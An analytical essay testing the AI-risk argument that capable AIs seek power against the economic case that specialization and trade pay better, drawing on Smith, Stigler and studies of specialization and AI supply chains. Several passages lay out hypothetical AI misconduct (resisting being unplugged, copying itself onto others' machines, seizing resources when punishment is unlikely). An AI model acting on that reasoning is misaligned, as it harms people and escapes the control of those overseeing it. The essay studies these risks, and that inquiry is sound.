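# Specialization, Trade and Power: Whether an AI in a Trading Economy Gains More by Exchange than by Accumulation

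## The case for seeking power and the economic reply to it

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have long argued that a capable AI would try to gather money, computing power, energy and control over its surroundings, almost regardless of its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a short conference talk on the paper, is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It has a reason to resist being unplugged, because it would then win no more games, and a reason to break into other machines and copy itself onto them, because more computers would improve its play. Almost any other goal would also be easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter, and a robot that values only chess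 has no reason to care who loses them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis holds that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This applies even to modest goals. An AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as it had no better use for them. But Bostrom added that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to do it, or for one competing with others of similar strength. The thesis is still a standard part of the case for worry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that more power and resources improve an AI's chances of achieving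 its goals, whatever they are.

The thesis concerns what would be useful for an agent to have, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that how the agent would get it is a separate question. Money serves many of his goals, and he is glad to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He attributes this to the fact that he also values people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An AI might value none of these, and the economic reply to the case for power-seeking tries not to rely on them. It holds that even an agent that cared only about its own goal would serve that goal better by specializing in one kind of work and buying whatever else it needed.

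People and nations have grown rich by specializing and trading. Hardly anyone in a wealthy country grows their own food, sews their own clothes and wires their own house. Singapore imports nearly all its food and is far richer than most countries that feed themselves. Adam Smith explained part of the gain in 1776 with a pin factory whose workers each did one or two steps, and David Ricardo argued in 1817 that even when one country is worse at making everything, it and its trading partner can both gain from trade. The same argument implies that an AI whose goal is to prove theorems should do the work it does best, sell some of it, and buy its electricity from a power company instead of taking over the grid.

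The economic reply is nearly as old as the worry. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) traces it to J. Storrs Hall, who in 2007 expected powerful AIs to behave ethically in order to gain from trade, and to Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. *AGI and war*, an essay responding to the economist Garett Jones, addresses a blunter argument that the powerful today mostly trade with the powerless instead of destroying them, and there is no obvious reason still greater power would change that. Even Bostrom partly agrees, noting that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own.

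### The terms

*Specialization* means concentrating on a narrow range of work and getting other things from other people, as a plumber does when she fits pipes all week and buys her bread. If she spent an afternoon baking instead, she would have to pay for flour and would also lose the fee from a boiler job. That lost fee is her *opportunity cost*, which is what an agent gives up by doing one thing instead of its best alternative. A household that grew its own food, spun its own cloth and dug its own well would live in *autarky*, meaning that it would supply its own needs without trade.

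Suppose the baker would need a whole day to mend a leak that the plumber can mend in an hour, while the plumber would need half a day to bake a week's bread that would take the baker twenty extra minutes. If the plumber mends the leak and the baker bakes the bread, together they save well over a day. That saving is their *gains from trade*, meaning what the parties to an exchange have beyond what each would have had alone.

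An *outside option* is what a party gets if it does not make the deal. Suppose someone is selling a bicycle to a neighbor. The seller's outside option is a shop's offer of $100, and the neighbor's is to buy a similar bicycle from the shop for $180. Any price in between leaves both better off. *Expropriation* is taking another's goods, land or labor without agreed payment, which here would mean stealing the bicycle. The possibility of theft matters even if no one steals anything. If a neighbor without scruples puts the expected trouble of stealing the bicycle at only $60, they will not pay more than $60 for it, and the seller would do better to sell it to the shop before it is stolen.

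*General-purpose power* covers resources and abilities useful for almost any goal, such as money, computing power, energy, weapons and political control. Household savings are a simple example because they can pay for a boiler, a holiday or a lawyer, whereas a plumber's pipe bender only bends pipes. A specialist who earns well therefore acquires some general-purpose power. The economic reply is an objection only to an agent leaving its best line of work to build up the means of doing everything itself, or of making others do it.

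### Six premises

Set out in full, the reply needs six claims:

1. Specializing raises output, and raises it more in larger markets.
2. An agent that is better at everything still gains from exchange.
3. Others' work stays worth buying even when the AI can copy itself.
4. Exchange yields more than seizure.
5. The agent can rely on exchange to last.
6. A partner's gains do not endanger the agent.

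From these it follows that the AI does better by specializing than by gathering general-purpose power.

Larger markets allow more specialization (premise 1). For example, a shop that repairs only violins can find enough customers in a big city but not in a village. This implies that an AI benefits from having many customers and suppliers, and so has a reason not to shrink the economy around it.

An agent that is better at everything (premise 2) can still gain from trade because of opportunity cost. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best humans, that needs zinc and can produce it more efficiently than people can. Computing time spent on zinc can't be used to design nanomachines, so the AI does better by leaving the zinc to humans. This can hold even when the weaker party's work is unimpressive. AI Impacts'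 *We don't trade with ants* estimates that an ant colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day in food, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour.

That reasoning assumes the AI's time is scarce, which it may not be if the AI can copy itself (premise 3). A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one because her time is limited. If she could copy herself for less than the secretary's wage, she would have no reason to hire one. An AI needs chips and electricity to run more copies of itself, and it can get more of both.

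Bostrom worried that exchange might not last (premise 5). He allowed that circumstances might make promoting human welfare the best way for an AI to pursue an unrelated goal, such as calculating the digits of pi. But if the AI came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its conduct would change at once. Exchange also requires parties that can make a bargain. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of mosquitoes. People would happily supply them with stored blood if they stopped biting, and both species would gain. The deal is impossible because mosquitoes cannot make or keep agreements, not because humans are stronger.

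The last premise, about a partner's gains, comes from relations between states. A country that sells steel to its neighbor gets paid, but the neighbor may use the steel to make cannon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes governments in this position, where those that do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do. An AI with strong rivals could be in the same position, and might turn down a profitable sale because of what the buyer would do with the goods.

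The premises can fail separately, with different results. If copies of the AI can do everything people do more cheaply, the AI stops buying human work, but that alone gives it no reason to rob anyone. If human work stays valuable but seizure takes almost no effort or risk, the AI may take from people, or force them to work, because they produce something it wants.

### Trade compared with what?

"Trade pays" is an unfinished sentence. It can mean that trade pays better than isolation, than taking, or than making the thing oneself, and people who argue about AI and comparative advantage (having a lower opportunity cost than someone else) often have different endings in mind. Thompson's zinc, with invented numbers, keeps them apart. Let the cost of a shipment be counted in hours of the AI's computing time:

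| How the AI gets the zinc | Cost in hours |
|---|---|
| Alone, with the machines it already has | 50 |
| By buying it | 10 |
| From a new automated mine run by its own copies | 8 |
| By seizing it | 3, plus the expected punishment |

Trade is 40 hours better than isolation but 2 hours worse than self-supply, and it is better than taking only while the expected punishment exceeds 7 hours. We can't infer either of the last two results from the 40-hour gain over isolation.

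Ricardo's theorem compares trade with isolation, and premises 1 and 2 matter to that comparison. Premise 6 matters too, because an agent that fears its partner's gains may prefer not to trade at all. The theorem assumes that each side could keep what it has and live on that. Another commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* objects to this assumption. The theorem shows that two parties do at least as well by trading as by leaving each other alone, but it does not rule out that one of them could do better still by killing the other and taking everything.

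Leaving others alone also means giving up some resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that encloses the Sun to collect its energy. Leaving a gap large enough to light the Earth would reduce the energy it collects by 4.5 parts in ten billion. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77.18. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would hardly miss this amount, but that this is not enough to make him give it away.

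Premise 4 concerns whether trading is better than taking, and premise 5 concerns the same choice when the balance of strength can change. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky, who denies that Ricardo's law would have shown Europeans to be better off trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, since Native American labor was not necessarily worth more than the land. *Comparative advantage and AI* goes further and claims that Europeans "didn't trade much" with them, which a reader corrected. The fur and deerskin trades were large, and wampum, the shell beads of the coastal peoples, was at times legal currency in Massachusetts. The correction is historically sound, but it does not refute Yudkowsky's argument. Colonists bought furs and took land in the same centuries, so profitable trade in furs did not protect the land.

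*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses an example to show how tempting it can be for an AI to take resources rather than trade for them. In it, you make 100 cat videos a day, and an AI could make 500 with the energy you spend on one. Your daily energy is therefore worth 50,000 videos to the AI. Even a one-in-50,000 chance of seizing that energy is worth one video on average, so the AI holds back only if it expects to lose more than that by trying. The more productive the AI becomes, the more it would gain by seizing your energy. The essay concludes that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with you if you already have guarantees against seizure, but will not protect you otherwise.

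Thompson's simplest model makes those guarantees precise. The AI chooses between buying zinc and stealing it, and if it steals, humans choose whether to punish it. The AI's payoff is S from unpunished theft, E from trade and −P from theft followed by punishment, with S > E > −P. Humans lose H if they let a theft go and C if they recover the zinc and punish the thief, so they will punish only when C is less than H. The AI can work this out in advance, so it trades when C is less than H and steals when C is greater. How good humans are at producing zinc affects the choice only through the size of their loss.

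Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach a similar condition from a more abstract model. Their agent divides its efforts among regions of the universe, and it strips a region it does not care about whenever doing so yields a net gain in useful resources. It trades with the inhabitants only as long as trade brings in more than force would. They think it reasonable to expect trade while the machine is not much stronger than humanity as a whole. However, the model has only one planner and treats everyone else as part of the environment, with reactions the planner can predict, so it reveals little about a world in which several strong agents watch one another.

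Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds that much depends on how strong the agent already is. He considers an agent with randomly chosen goals and asks when an observer could predict its choices from the usefulness of power. Often the observer could not, because there may be no way to rank the agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, and such an agent is also the most likely to find seizure easy.

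The remaining comparison is between buying and self-supply. An agent can supply itself without robbing anyone or cutting itself off from trade. A restaurant that bakes its own bread still buys flour, and an AI could likewise pay for ore and electricity while running its own smelter with its own copies. People would lose it as a customer without losing anything they owned. Premise 3 is the most directly relevant here. Premise 1 also matters, because an outside supplier with many customers can often produce more cheaply than a firm producing only for itself. Premise 5 is relevant because a restaurant that could buy its bread for less may still keep its oven if it doubts that the baker will be open next year.

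## Why dividing work raises output, and how market size limits it

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* with a small pin factory he had seen himself. In the first chapter, *Of the Division of Labor* (Econlib's online edition), he counted about eighteen operations in making a pin, such as drawing out the wire, cutting it, sharpening the point and fixing the head. Ten men shared these operations and on a good day made more than 48,000 pins, or 4,800 each. Smith thought that a man working alone, without training in the trade, could not have made twenty in a day, and perhaps not even one.

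This puts the gain at 240 to 1 or more, but the ratio includes the gain from learning the trade as well as from dividing the work, because Smith's lone worker has never learned to make pins. His figures for nails allow a fairer comparison. A smith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day. One who often made them, but not as his main trade, could make 800 to 1,000. Boys who had never done any other work could make over 2,300. Full-time nail-makers therefore made between two and three times as many nails as part-time ones, which is a large gain but far below 240 to 1.

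Smith named three causes. The first was dexterity, which the nails illustrate. The second was the time saved by not switching tasks. A country weaver with a small farm must walk between his loom and his field, and Smith thought that people also dawdle when they start something new. The third was machinery, because a worker who thinks about one operation all day is more likely to find an easier way to do it. Smith told of a boy who tied a string to the valve of a steam engine so that it would open and shut without him while he played. An editor's note to *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, the next chapter in Econlib's edition, calls this story largely mythical.

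The economist Allyn Young thought Smith had missed the main point about machines. Young (1928) explained in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* that dividing a complicated job turns it into a series of simple steps, some of which a machine can do. This doesn't require inventive workers. Smith himself doubted that workers would be inventive, since he wrote later in his book that a life spent on a few simple operations makes a man "stupid and ignorant".

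Some work is hard to divide. Plowing, sowing and reaping come at different times of year, so the same person usually does all three. Smith suggested that this was why rich countries were further ahead of poor ones in manufacturing than in farming. Poland was much poorer than France and had hardly any manufactures, but its grain was as cheap as French grain of the same quality.

### Why identical people gain by specializing

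Smith thought that differences in talent were mostly a result of specialization, not its cause. In the second chapter, he argued that a philosopher and a street porter were probably much alike until they were six or eight, and that their work then made them different. Dogs differ far more by nature, but a mastiff's strength is of no use to a greyhound because dogs cannot trade. Because people can trade, a man who is a little quicker at making bows can make them all day and exchange them for venison, and with practice he becomes much better at it.

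In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy assume that all workers start out identical and that specialization produces most of the differences between them. A surgeon is better at operating than a doctor who does it occasionally, partly because she gets more practice and partly because she has more reason to study surgery.

In the simplest version of the argument, dividing work raises output only because each task takes a fixed time to learn. Suppose making a chair takes five tasks, one of which is weaving the cane seat. Each task takes four years to learn, and a career lasts forty years. A trained worker can do 1,000 tasks a year, enough for 200 chairs. A worker who learns k tasks, each taking L years, in a career of T years has T − kL years left for production. The last row of the table assumes that each task can be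 split into halves that take two years each to learn.

| What each worker learns | Years learning | Years producing | Chairs per worker over a career |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five tasks | 20 | 20 | 4,000 |
| One task | 4 | 36 | 7,200 |
| Half of one task | 2 | 38 | 7,600 |

Output per worker rises by 80 percent when each worker learns one task instead of five, even though the workers are identical. Splitting the tasks again adds much less, because little learning time is left to save. Even if learning took no time, a worker could make at most 8,000 chairs. To make more, specialists would have to get faster with practice or use better tools, as Smith and Young thought they would.

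### The extent of the market

The example also shows why specialization needs customers. Suppose a village buys only 4,000 chairs in forty years. One worker who has learned all five tasks can make them. Five specialists could make them too, but each would spend four years learning and four years working, then have no work for the other thirty-two. If the village buys 36,000 chairs, it needs either nine all-rounders or five specialists. The nine all-rounders spend a total of 180 years on training, and the specialists spend 20. The gain comes from teaching each skill to one person instead of nine, so it appears only when there is more work than one person can do.

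Smith argues in his third chapter that the extent of the market limits the division of labour. In his example, a nailer in the Scottish Highlands who made 1,000 nails a day for 300 days a year would produce 300,000 nails, but could not sell even one day's output in a year. A Highland farmer had to be his own butcher, baker and brewer, and a country carpenter also made wheels, plows and carts. A porter could earn a living only in a large town.

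Cheaper transport enlarges the market without adding any people. In Smith's example, a wagon with two men and eight horses took about six weeks to carry four tons each way between London and Edinburgh. A ship with six or eight men carried 200 tons each way in about the same time, which would have taken fifty wagons, a hundred men and 400 horses. Smith concluded that trades divide first along coasts and navigable rivers, and often much later inland. Econlib's notes say he probably exaggerated the ship's advantage, citing an 1805 estimate that such a wagon could carry eight tons, though the ship would still replace twenty-five wagons at that load.

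Young added that specialization itself enlarges the market. A market's size depends on people's buying power, which depends on what they produce. If nailers become more productive, they can offer more nails for bread and coal. Bakers and miners then have a larger market and can specialize more. Young concluded that the division of labor depends in large part on the division of labor. The process can continue with a constant population and no new science, as long as buyers want more when prices fall and larger output still lowers costs.

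Special tools become worth making as sales grow. It would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive one nail, and Henry Ford's methods would have been far too expensive for a hundred cars. As sales grow further, there is enough demand for separate businesses to make the tools. Young pointed out that the early printers' successors include makers of paper, ink, type and printing machinery as well as printers. George Stigler later applied the same reasoning to the stages of production that firms hand over to others. Young also thought that even a dictator with perfect foresight could not fit fifty years of ordinary progress into a few, because people have to learn new trades and capital takes time to build up.

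### When coordination costs bind first

Many pediatricians in a large city do the same work and compete for the same patients. If market size were the main limit on specialization, each would have a different specialty. Becker and Murphy explain the overlap by the difficulty of coordinating specialists. Parents often don't know what is wrong with their child, and if each pediatrician treated only one disease, parents might have to see several before finding the right one. Some pediatricians do specialize in cancer or liver disease, where the extra knowledge is worth the added coordination.

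Coordination costs take several forms. People who receive a small share of the team's output have more reason to shirk. A specialist whose step is essential can hold up the others and demand more money. The more specialists there are, the more likely it is that a delivery fails or someone passes on the wrong information. In Becker and Murphy's model, the benefit per worker, B(n), and the coordination cost per worker, C(n), both rise with n, the number of specialists in a team. The best team size is where one more specialist adds as much to cost as to benefit. Market size limits specialization if the whole market has fewer workers than that; otherwise, coordination costs limit it.

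To use invented numbers, if working in a team of n people gives each worker a benefit of 10√n at a cost of n, the net benefit per worker is greatest when n is 25. In a hamlet of ten people, everyone would join one team and would gain from having more neighbors. A city of 10,000 would have 400 teams of 25, and if it grew, it would have more teams but workers would not specialize further. If the cost fell by half to n/2, perhaps because courts became better at enforcing contracts, the best team size would rise to 100 and each worker's net output would double from 25 to 50.

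Becker and Murphy claim that coordination is usually what limits the division of labor in the modern world. They also think growing knowledge matters more than growing markets, because it makes narrow specialties more worthwhile. Probably no more than 15 percent of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent in the United States by the late twentieth. Smith's pins were cheap to ship, so Becker and Murphy ask why England's pin factories didn't merge and divide the work further, if a larger market allowed finer division.

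They answer that combining the factories would have cost more than it gained, but they admit that the factories may instead have made pins of different quality or served separate local markets. Most of the examples on both sides are similarly ambiguous. A city has more customers than a village, but its specialists are also closer together and easier to coordinate, so finding more specialists in cities does not by itself show whether market size or easier coordination is responsible.

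### Doctors, lawyers and French cities

Researchers have tested whether larger markets have more specialization. Baumgardner (1988), in *Physicians' Services and the Division of Labor across Local Markets*, found that American doctors specialized more where local conditions raised the demand for medical care. Even within a specialty, the range of procedures doctors performed varied systematically from place to place, which job titles alone would not show.

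A large city may have more legal work than a small town, and also different kinds of it. Garicano and Hubbard (2009), in *Specialization, Firms, and Markets*, tried to separate these two differences. They used 1992 US census records on 26,151 law offices and 219,033 lawyers, about half of all lawyers in private practice. The records showed how many lawyers in each office worked mainly in one field. For their main comparison, they kept only small, fairly isolated markets. Lubbock, Texas, has about twice as many jobs as Abilene and may have roughly twice as much of the same legal work, but Houston, with eighteen times as many jobs, probably has work of a different kind.

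After they also adjusted for local industries and employer size, the share of law offices' revenue from individual clients did not vary significantly with market size, so the larger markets seem to have had more of the same work. Lawyers in those markets were still more likely to specialize, across a broad range of fields. Related work by Garicano and Hubbard found more junior lawyers per partner in larger markets. In their model, this happens because a large market lets experts use knowledge that is hard to acquire more often, the same reasoning as in the chair example.

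The change over time is harder to interpret. The share of American lawyers in general practice fell from 44 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 1992, while the number of lawyers rose by nearly half. Lawyers may have specialized more because demand for legal work grew, as Smith would expect, or because there was more law to know, as Becker and Murphy would expect.

Duranton and Jayet (2011), in *Is the Division of Labour Limited by the Extent of the Market?*, studied almost the whole French economy, using a quarter of the full-time workforce in the 1990 census. They compared 360 urban areas and 454 occupations. Within each industry, they ranked occupations by how many people did them, assuming that rare occupations are usually specialized. Glass blowers and private archivists were among the rarest, and secretaries were the most common. After adjusting for differences in cities' industries, they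 found that, relative to the most common quarter of occupations, the rarest quarter was about 70 percent more frequent in Paris than in the smallest cities. The difference was almost 90 percent in manufacturing and about 40 percent in consumer services.

The pattern remained when Duranton and Jayet compared managers only with managers and manual workers only with manual workers, so it does not simply reflect Paris having more managers, who are rare in many industries. They did not measure how much more the specialists produced. Output per worker generally rises by 3 to 8 percent when a city's population doubles, but specialization is only one possible reason. Duranton and Jayet's results support Smith's claim that larger markets have more specialists, but they do not show whether market size or coordination more often limits specialization.

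### Dependence on customers and suppliers

Smith ended his first chapter with the example of a day laborer's woolen coat. Making it took a shepherd, a wool sorter, a dyer, a spinner and a weaver, as well as the sailors who brought the dyes. Making the shepherd's shears took miners, furnace builders and smiths. He concluded that the poorest person in a rich country relied on the work of many thousands of others.

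A specialist is productive only while the other specialists keep working. If the other four trades in the chair example disappeared, the worker who weaves the seats would need sixteen years to learn them before finishing a chair. If people stopped buying chairs, that worker would earn nothing from weaving seats, however skilled. The risk also affects how much specialization is sensible, since Becker and Murphy count breakdowns in supply among the costs of coordination. Smith noted that the Danube was of little use to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary because none of them controlled it all the way to the Black Sea, and whoever held the lower river could block their trade.

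An AI that designed medicines and bought its chips and electricity would depend on its suppliers and customers in the same way. This gives it a reason to preserve their work and buying power, but no reason to preserve any particular person who provides them. Since identical workers can gain by specializing, some of those suppliers and customers could be copies of the AI.

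## When firms make their own inputs and when they buy them

*Vertical integration* means that one firm carries out several successive stages of production, and *vertical disintegration* means that it hands stages to separate firms, as printers did with ink and type. Stigler's *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951) uses Smith's theorem to explain why firms do one or the other.

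### A firm as a bundle of functions

Stigler asked why, if dividing work more finely always lowers costs, the largest firm in each industry doesn't drive out the rest. Becker and Murphy later raised much the same puzzle about pin factories. Stigler solved it by looking at the separate functions inside a firm. A cement company buys and stores limestone, burns and grinds it, bags the cement, sells it and gives its customers credit. Some of these functions get cheaper per bag as output grows, while others get more expensive and keep the company from growing without limit.

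The company could still leave the functions that get cheaper with scale to a specialist serving the whole industry. Stigler thought firms often keep them because the industry is too small to support a specialist. Suppose each bicycle maker in a country needs 10,000 saddles a year and can stitch them by hand for $10 each. A specialist could make them with a machine that costs $300,000 a year, plus $4 a saddle for materials, labor and delivery.

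| Bicycle makers | Saddles needed a year | Specialist's cost per saddle | What the makers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 | $14 | Stitch their own |
| 5 | 50,000 | $10 | Either |
| 10 | 100,000 | $7 | Buy |
| 30 | 300,000 | $5 | Buy |

The first specialist has no competitors, but it cannot charge more than the $10 its customers would spend on making a saddle themselves. With thirty bicycle makers, there is room for two specialists, each selling 150,000 saddles at a cost of $6 per saddle, and competition may push the price down toward $6. If the industry then shrinks to four makers, even a lone specialist's cost rises to $11.50 per saddle, which is above the $10 limit, so it closes and the makers go back to making their own saddles.

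When an input gets more expensive per unit as a firm makes more of it, the firm may make some and buy the rest. For example, a carmaker may cast some of its engine parts cheaply but buy the others, because casting all of them would raise its cost per part.

The cost of one function often depends on who performs the others, though the example assumes it does not. A steelworks saves fuel by processing its ingots while they are hot, and would lose that saving if another firm processed them. But managers who oversee many functions have less time for each. In 1911, Lancashire cotton firms that both spun and wove had an average of 47,634 spindles, while firms that only spun had 68,055. This suggests that giving up weaving let firms spin more, but the weavers showed the opposite pattern, and Stigler thought the question needed much more study.

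### Young, mature and declining industries

Stigler derived a life cycle for industries from this. A young industry needs materials and machines that nobody sells, so its firms make their own. They also have to train workers and persuade customers to try the product. Once the industry is large enough, specialists take over many of these tasks. When the industry declines, the specialists lose customers, and the surviving firms have to take the work back.

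The makers of cotton textile machinery followed much of this course. At first each mill had its own machine shop. The shops became separate businesses, which gradually gave up sidelines such as locomotives and machine tools. When the cotton market declined in the 1920s, they took on paper machinery, oil burners and refrigerators. They became less specialized, as Stigler expected, but by adding products rather than by taking back an earlier stage of production.

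Stigler's best example of a mature industry was the Birmingham gun trade, which employed 5,800 people in 1861. The master gun-maker usually owned only a warehouse. He bought barrels, locks and triggers from independent makers and passed them along a series of craftsmen who each did one operation. Stigler took the later success of American methods as a sign that this arrangement was bad at technical experiment.

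Stigler's broadest evidence came from two surveys of American companies with more than one factory. In 1919, in 13 percent of them, one factory's output was another's raw material. By 1937 the share was 10 percent. But companies with more than one factory had probably grown in importance, so Stigler admitted that integrated firms might have been making a larger share of all goods.

Counting companies that own successive stages of production can overstate how many make their own inputs. *Vertical Integration and Market Structure*, a research review by Bresnahan and Levin (2012), reports a finding by Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson about factories that had the same owner and were in industries where one could supply the other. These factories dealt mostly with outsiders rather than with each other. Many owners of both stages are therefore not supplying themselves, and may own both to share managers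 or know-how.

### When growth leads to more integration

In *Market size and vertical integration*, Elberfeld (2002) tested Stigler's prediction that larger markets have less vertical integration, using a model in which firms choose how to organize themselves. The prediction holds if new firms can enter freely and firms compete. If entry into the input market is restricted, or if input producers collude, larger markets have more integration.

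In the saddle example, this could happen if the saddle makers agreed to keep the price at $10 while each bicycle maker grew until it needed 100,000 saddles a year. A bicycle maker could then buy its own machine and make saddles for $7 each. Stigler described a real case in Germany, where most steel companies had bought their coal on the market until a coal cartel raised prices and imposed rigid terms. Some of the largest then acquired their own mines to avoid the cartel, even though coal had plenty of buyers.

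A very large buyer may also have little to gain from sharing a supplier. Bresnahan and Levin give the example of computer chips. Once engineers had created a standard way of passing designs to factories, many firms designed chips and left manufacturing to plants that served many customers. Firms with small orders needed to share a plant, but Intel sold so many processors that it had no need to, and it kept designing and manufacturing its own.

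### Why specialists may not appear

An industry may not get specialist suppliers even when buying from them would be cheaper. Nobody will pay for a machine for making saddles without expecting enough customers, and no bicycle maker will close its stitching room before someone is selling saddles. *Entry and Vertical Disintegration* (de Fontenay and Hogendorn, 2006) models a similar trap. Each firm needs two inputs, and doubling the resources it puts into either one more than doubles the amount it makes. If trading between firms is cheap enough, they produce more when half of them make one input, half make the other, and they trade.

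If every firm makes all its own inputs, a firm that stops making one has nobody to buy it from. Full integration is therefore always an equilibrium: no firm can do better by changing course alone. Splitting production between firms also requires them to set aside abilities they already have, which they may refuse to do if they expect to need them again.

A large buyer can sometimes create competition among suppliers by helping them get started. *Markets, Contracts, and Hierarchies* models a market with a single buyer, where suppliers compete if entry is cheap enough. Sometimes it is cheap enough only because the buyer sponsors them. If entry remains expensive, only one supplier enters, and in some cases the buyer does best to integrate with it.

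Having only one supplier is a problem even if that supplier can cover its costs. Bresnahan and Levin consider a market so small that it supports only one producer of each of two complementary parts. The producers depend on each other, so they may haggle, and each may put off investments that the other could exploit. A single firm that makes both parts avoids these problems. In a larger market with several producers of each part, a firm that gets a bad offer can turn to another producer.

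### The record in other industries

Chemical manufacturers at first designed their own plants, although much of what they learned from one plant could be used in the next. Specialized engineering firms took over the work only after people had settled what such a firm would sell. According to Bresnahan and Levin, these firms made it easier for smaller chemical companies to compete, because a company no longer needed its own design department, which was hard to justify without many plants.

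Statistical tests give a less clear answer. Holmes found in 1999 that factories bought a larger share of their inputs where more of their own industry was nearby, as Stigler's theory predicts. Levy found in 1984 that industries with larger firms and faster-growing demand were more integrated. The growth result does not necessarily contradict the theory, because young industries often grow quickly and the theory predicts that they will be integrated. Bresnahan and Levin caution that too many other things differ between industries for such comparisons to settle much. They also note that where firms compete by spending on research or brands, a few firms can dominate however large demand becomes, so growth need not lead to disintegration.

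Large American firms became highly integrated in the late nineteenth century, when their markets were growing fast, which at first seems to contradict Stigler. Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, argues that new high-volume factories needed closer coordination than the markets of the time could provide, and that markets later became able to provide it. From the 1980s on, many integrated firms broke up. American carmakers spun off parts divisions such as Delphi and Visteon, and in 2002 IBM sold its American computer assembly operations.

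Firms needed standards as well as size to divide the work cleanly. A bank used to make a mortgage loan, hold it and collect the payments itself. Once standards for judging loan quality emerged, different firms could do each job. Langlois relies mainly on examples like these, but he mentions one that goes the other way. In the 1980s, Nicolas Hayek combined the remains of the fragmented Swiss watch industry into an integrated company after Japanese electronic watches had made its mechanical skills obsolete. Langlois thinks central control was the quickest way to reorganize, but the case would look much the same if the industry had taken work back because it was declining.

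### What AI companies make and buy

AI firms buy many of their inputs, although on Stigler's account firms in such a young industry should make much of what they need. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used automated searches of public documents to trace 37,472 links among 4,520 organizations, including investments and regulation as well as purchases. One specialist, Scale AI, has prepared training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, which compete with one another. In September 2026, Anthropic arranged to get computing from an outside supplier, according to Digital Journal's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026). Nvidia designs AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, as The Standard's *SpaceX targets in house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply* notes.

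The likely reason is that other industries had already created these suppliers. Video game players had paid for graphics chips, and online shops for data centers. Stigler called services such as railroads and banking "general specialties" because they are not tied to any one industry. A new industry in a rich economy can buy from such suppliers from the start.

AI companies have also been buying their suppliers and customers. In August 2026, SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI business, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant (Advisor Perspectives, *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition*, 2026). The deal gave SpaceX a product through which to sell its models. Cursor said it wanted access to computing power to build stronger models, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. A thin market does not explain the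 purchase well, since the two companies had been working together as separate firms since April.

Economic models offer other explanations. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a merger between a model developer and a company that deploys the model removes the license fee between them, so the merged firm has more reason to adapt its product to the model. But it can no longer switch to a rival model that might be cheaper to adapt. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) considers a developer that sells access to its model to companies it competes with for customers. It may try to hold these rivals back by means other than price. A company might therefore buy an application to gain an advantage over rivals, or sell its own to a model developer to avoid a disadvantage.

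Nvidia's recent investments also look strategic. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia buys into a third land and power company this month* that Nvidia took a minority stake in Cloverleaf Infrastructure, which obtains sites and electricity for data centers. The Information's *Nvidia is Using Land and Electricity Deals to Lock In Its Hardware* interprets these stakes as an attempt to secure data center capacity before rivals do.

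The clearest move toward self-supply is Terafab, a chip plant that SpaceX plans to build in Texas. In a filing quoted by Tom's Hardware, SpaceX presented the plant as a response to supply constraints, warned that the project might fail, and said it expected to keep buying much of its computing hardware from others. SpaceX also lacked long-term contracts with many of its direct chip suppliers. Electrek (2026) pointed out that, as of May 2026, SpaceX had no binding terms with its partners in the project.

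Chipmaking is decades old and full of specialists, unlike a young industry that has to make its own inputs because nobody sells them. But few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a newcomer would need years and billions of dollars to join them. Terafab is therefore closer to Elberfeld's exception, in which entry is restricted and a growing market leads to more integration. It also fits a theory by Dennis Carlton, described by Bresnahan and Levin, in which buyers who cannot count on the market to supply an input make it themselves or contract for it in advance.

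These cases are a poor sample because a company that buys a supplier or signs a large contract usually announces it, while one that keeps labeling its own data or writing its own tools has no deal to announce. Public records therefore cannot show what share of their inputs AI companies make themselves, or whether the industry is following Stigler's life cycle.

### Self-supply without a desire for power

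An AI might build its own smelter or chip plant because buying the metal or chips would cost more, though observers might take this as evidence that it wanted power. A bicycle maker in a three-firm industry stitches its own saddles because a specialist would have to charge $14 each, and it would stop if someone offered them for $7. An AI with unusual needs could be in the same position. If it were the only customer for some material or machine, an outside firm couldn't spread the cost over other buyers.

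One way to investigate why an AI makes its own inputs is to ask whether it would switch to a cheaper, reliable supplier if one appeared. Refusing would be some evidence that it has another aim, but not proof, because it might doubt that the supplier would last. Even if the motive is innocent, the result may not be harmless, because a chip plant built for lack of a supplier can also make chips for other purposes, which gives its owner general-purpose power.

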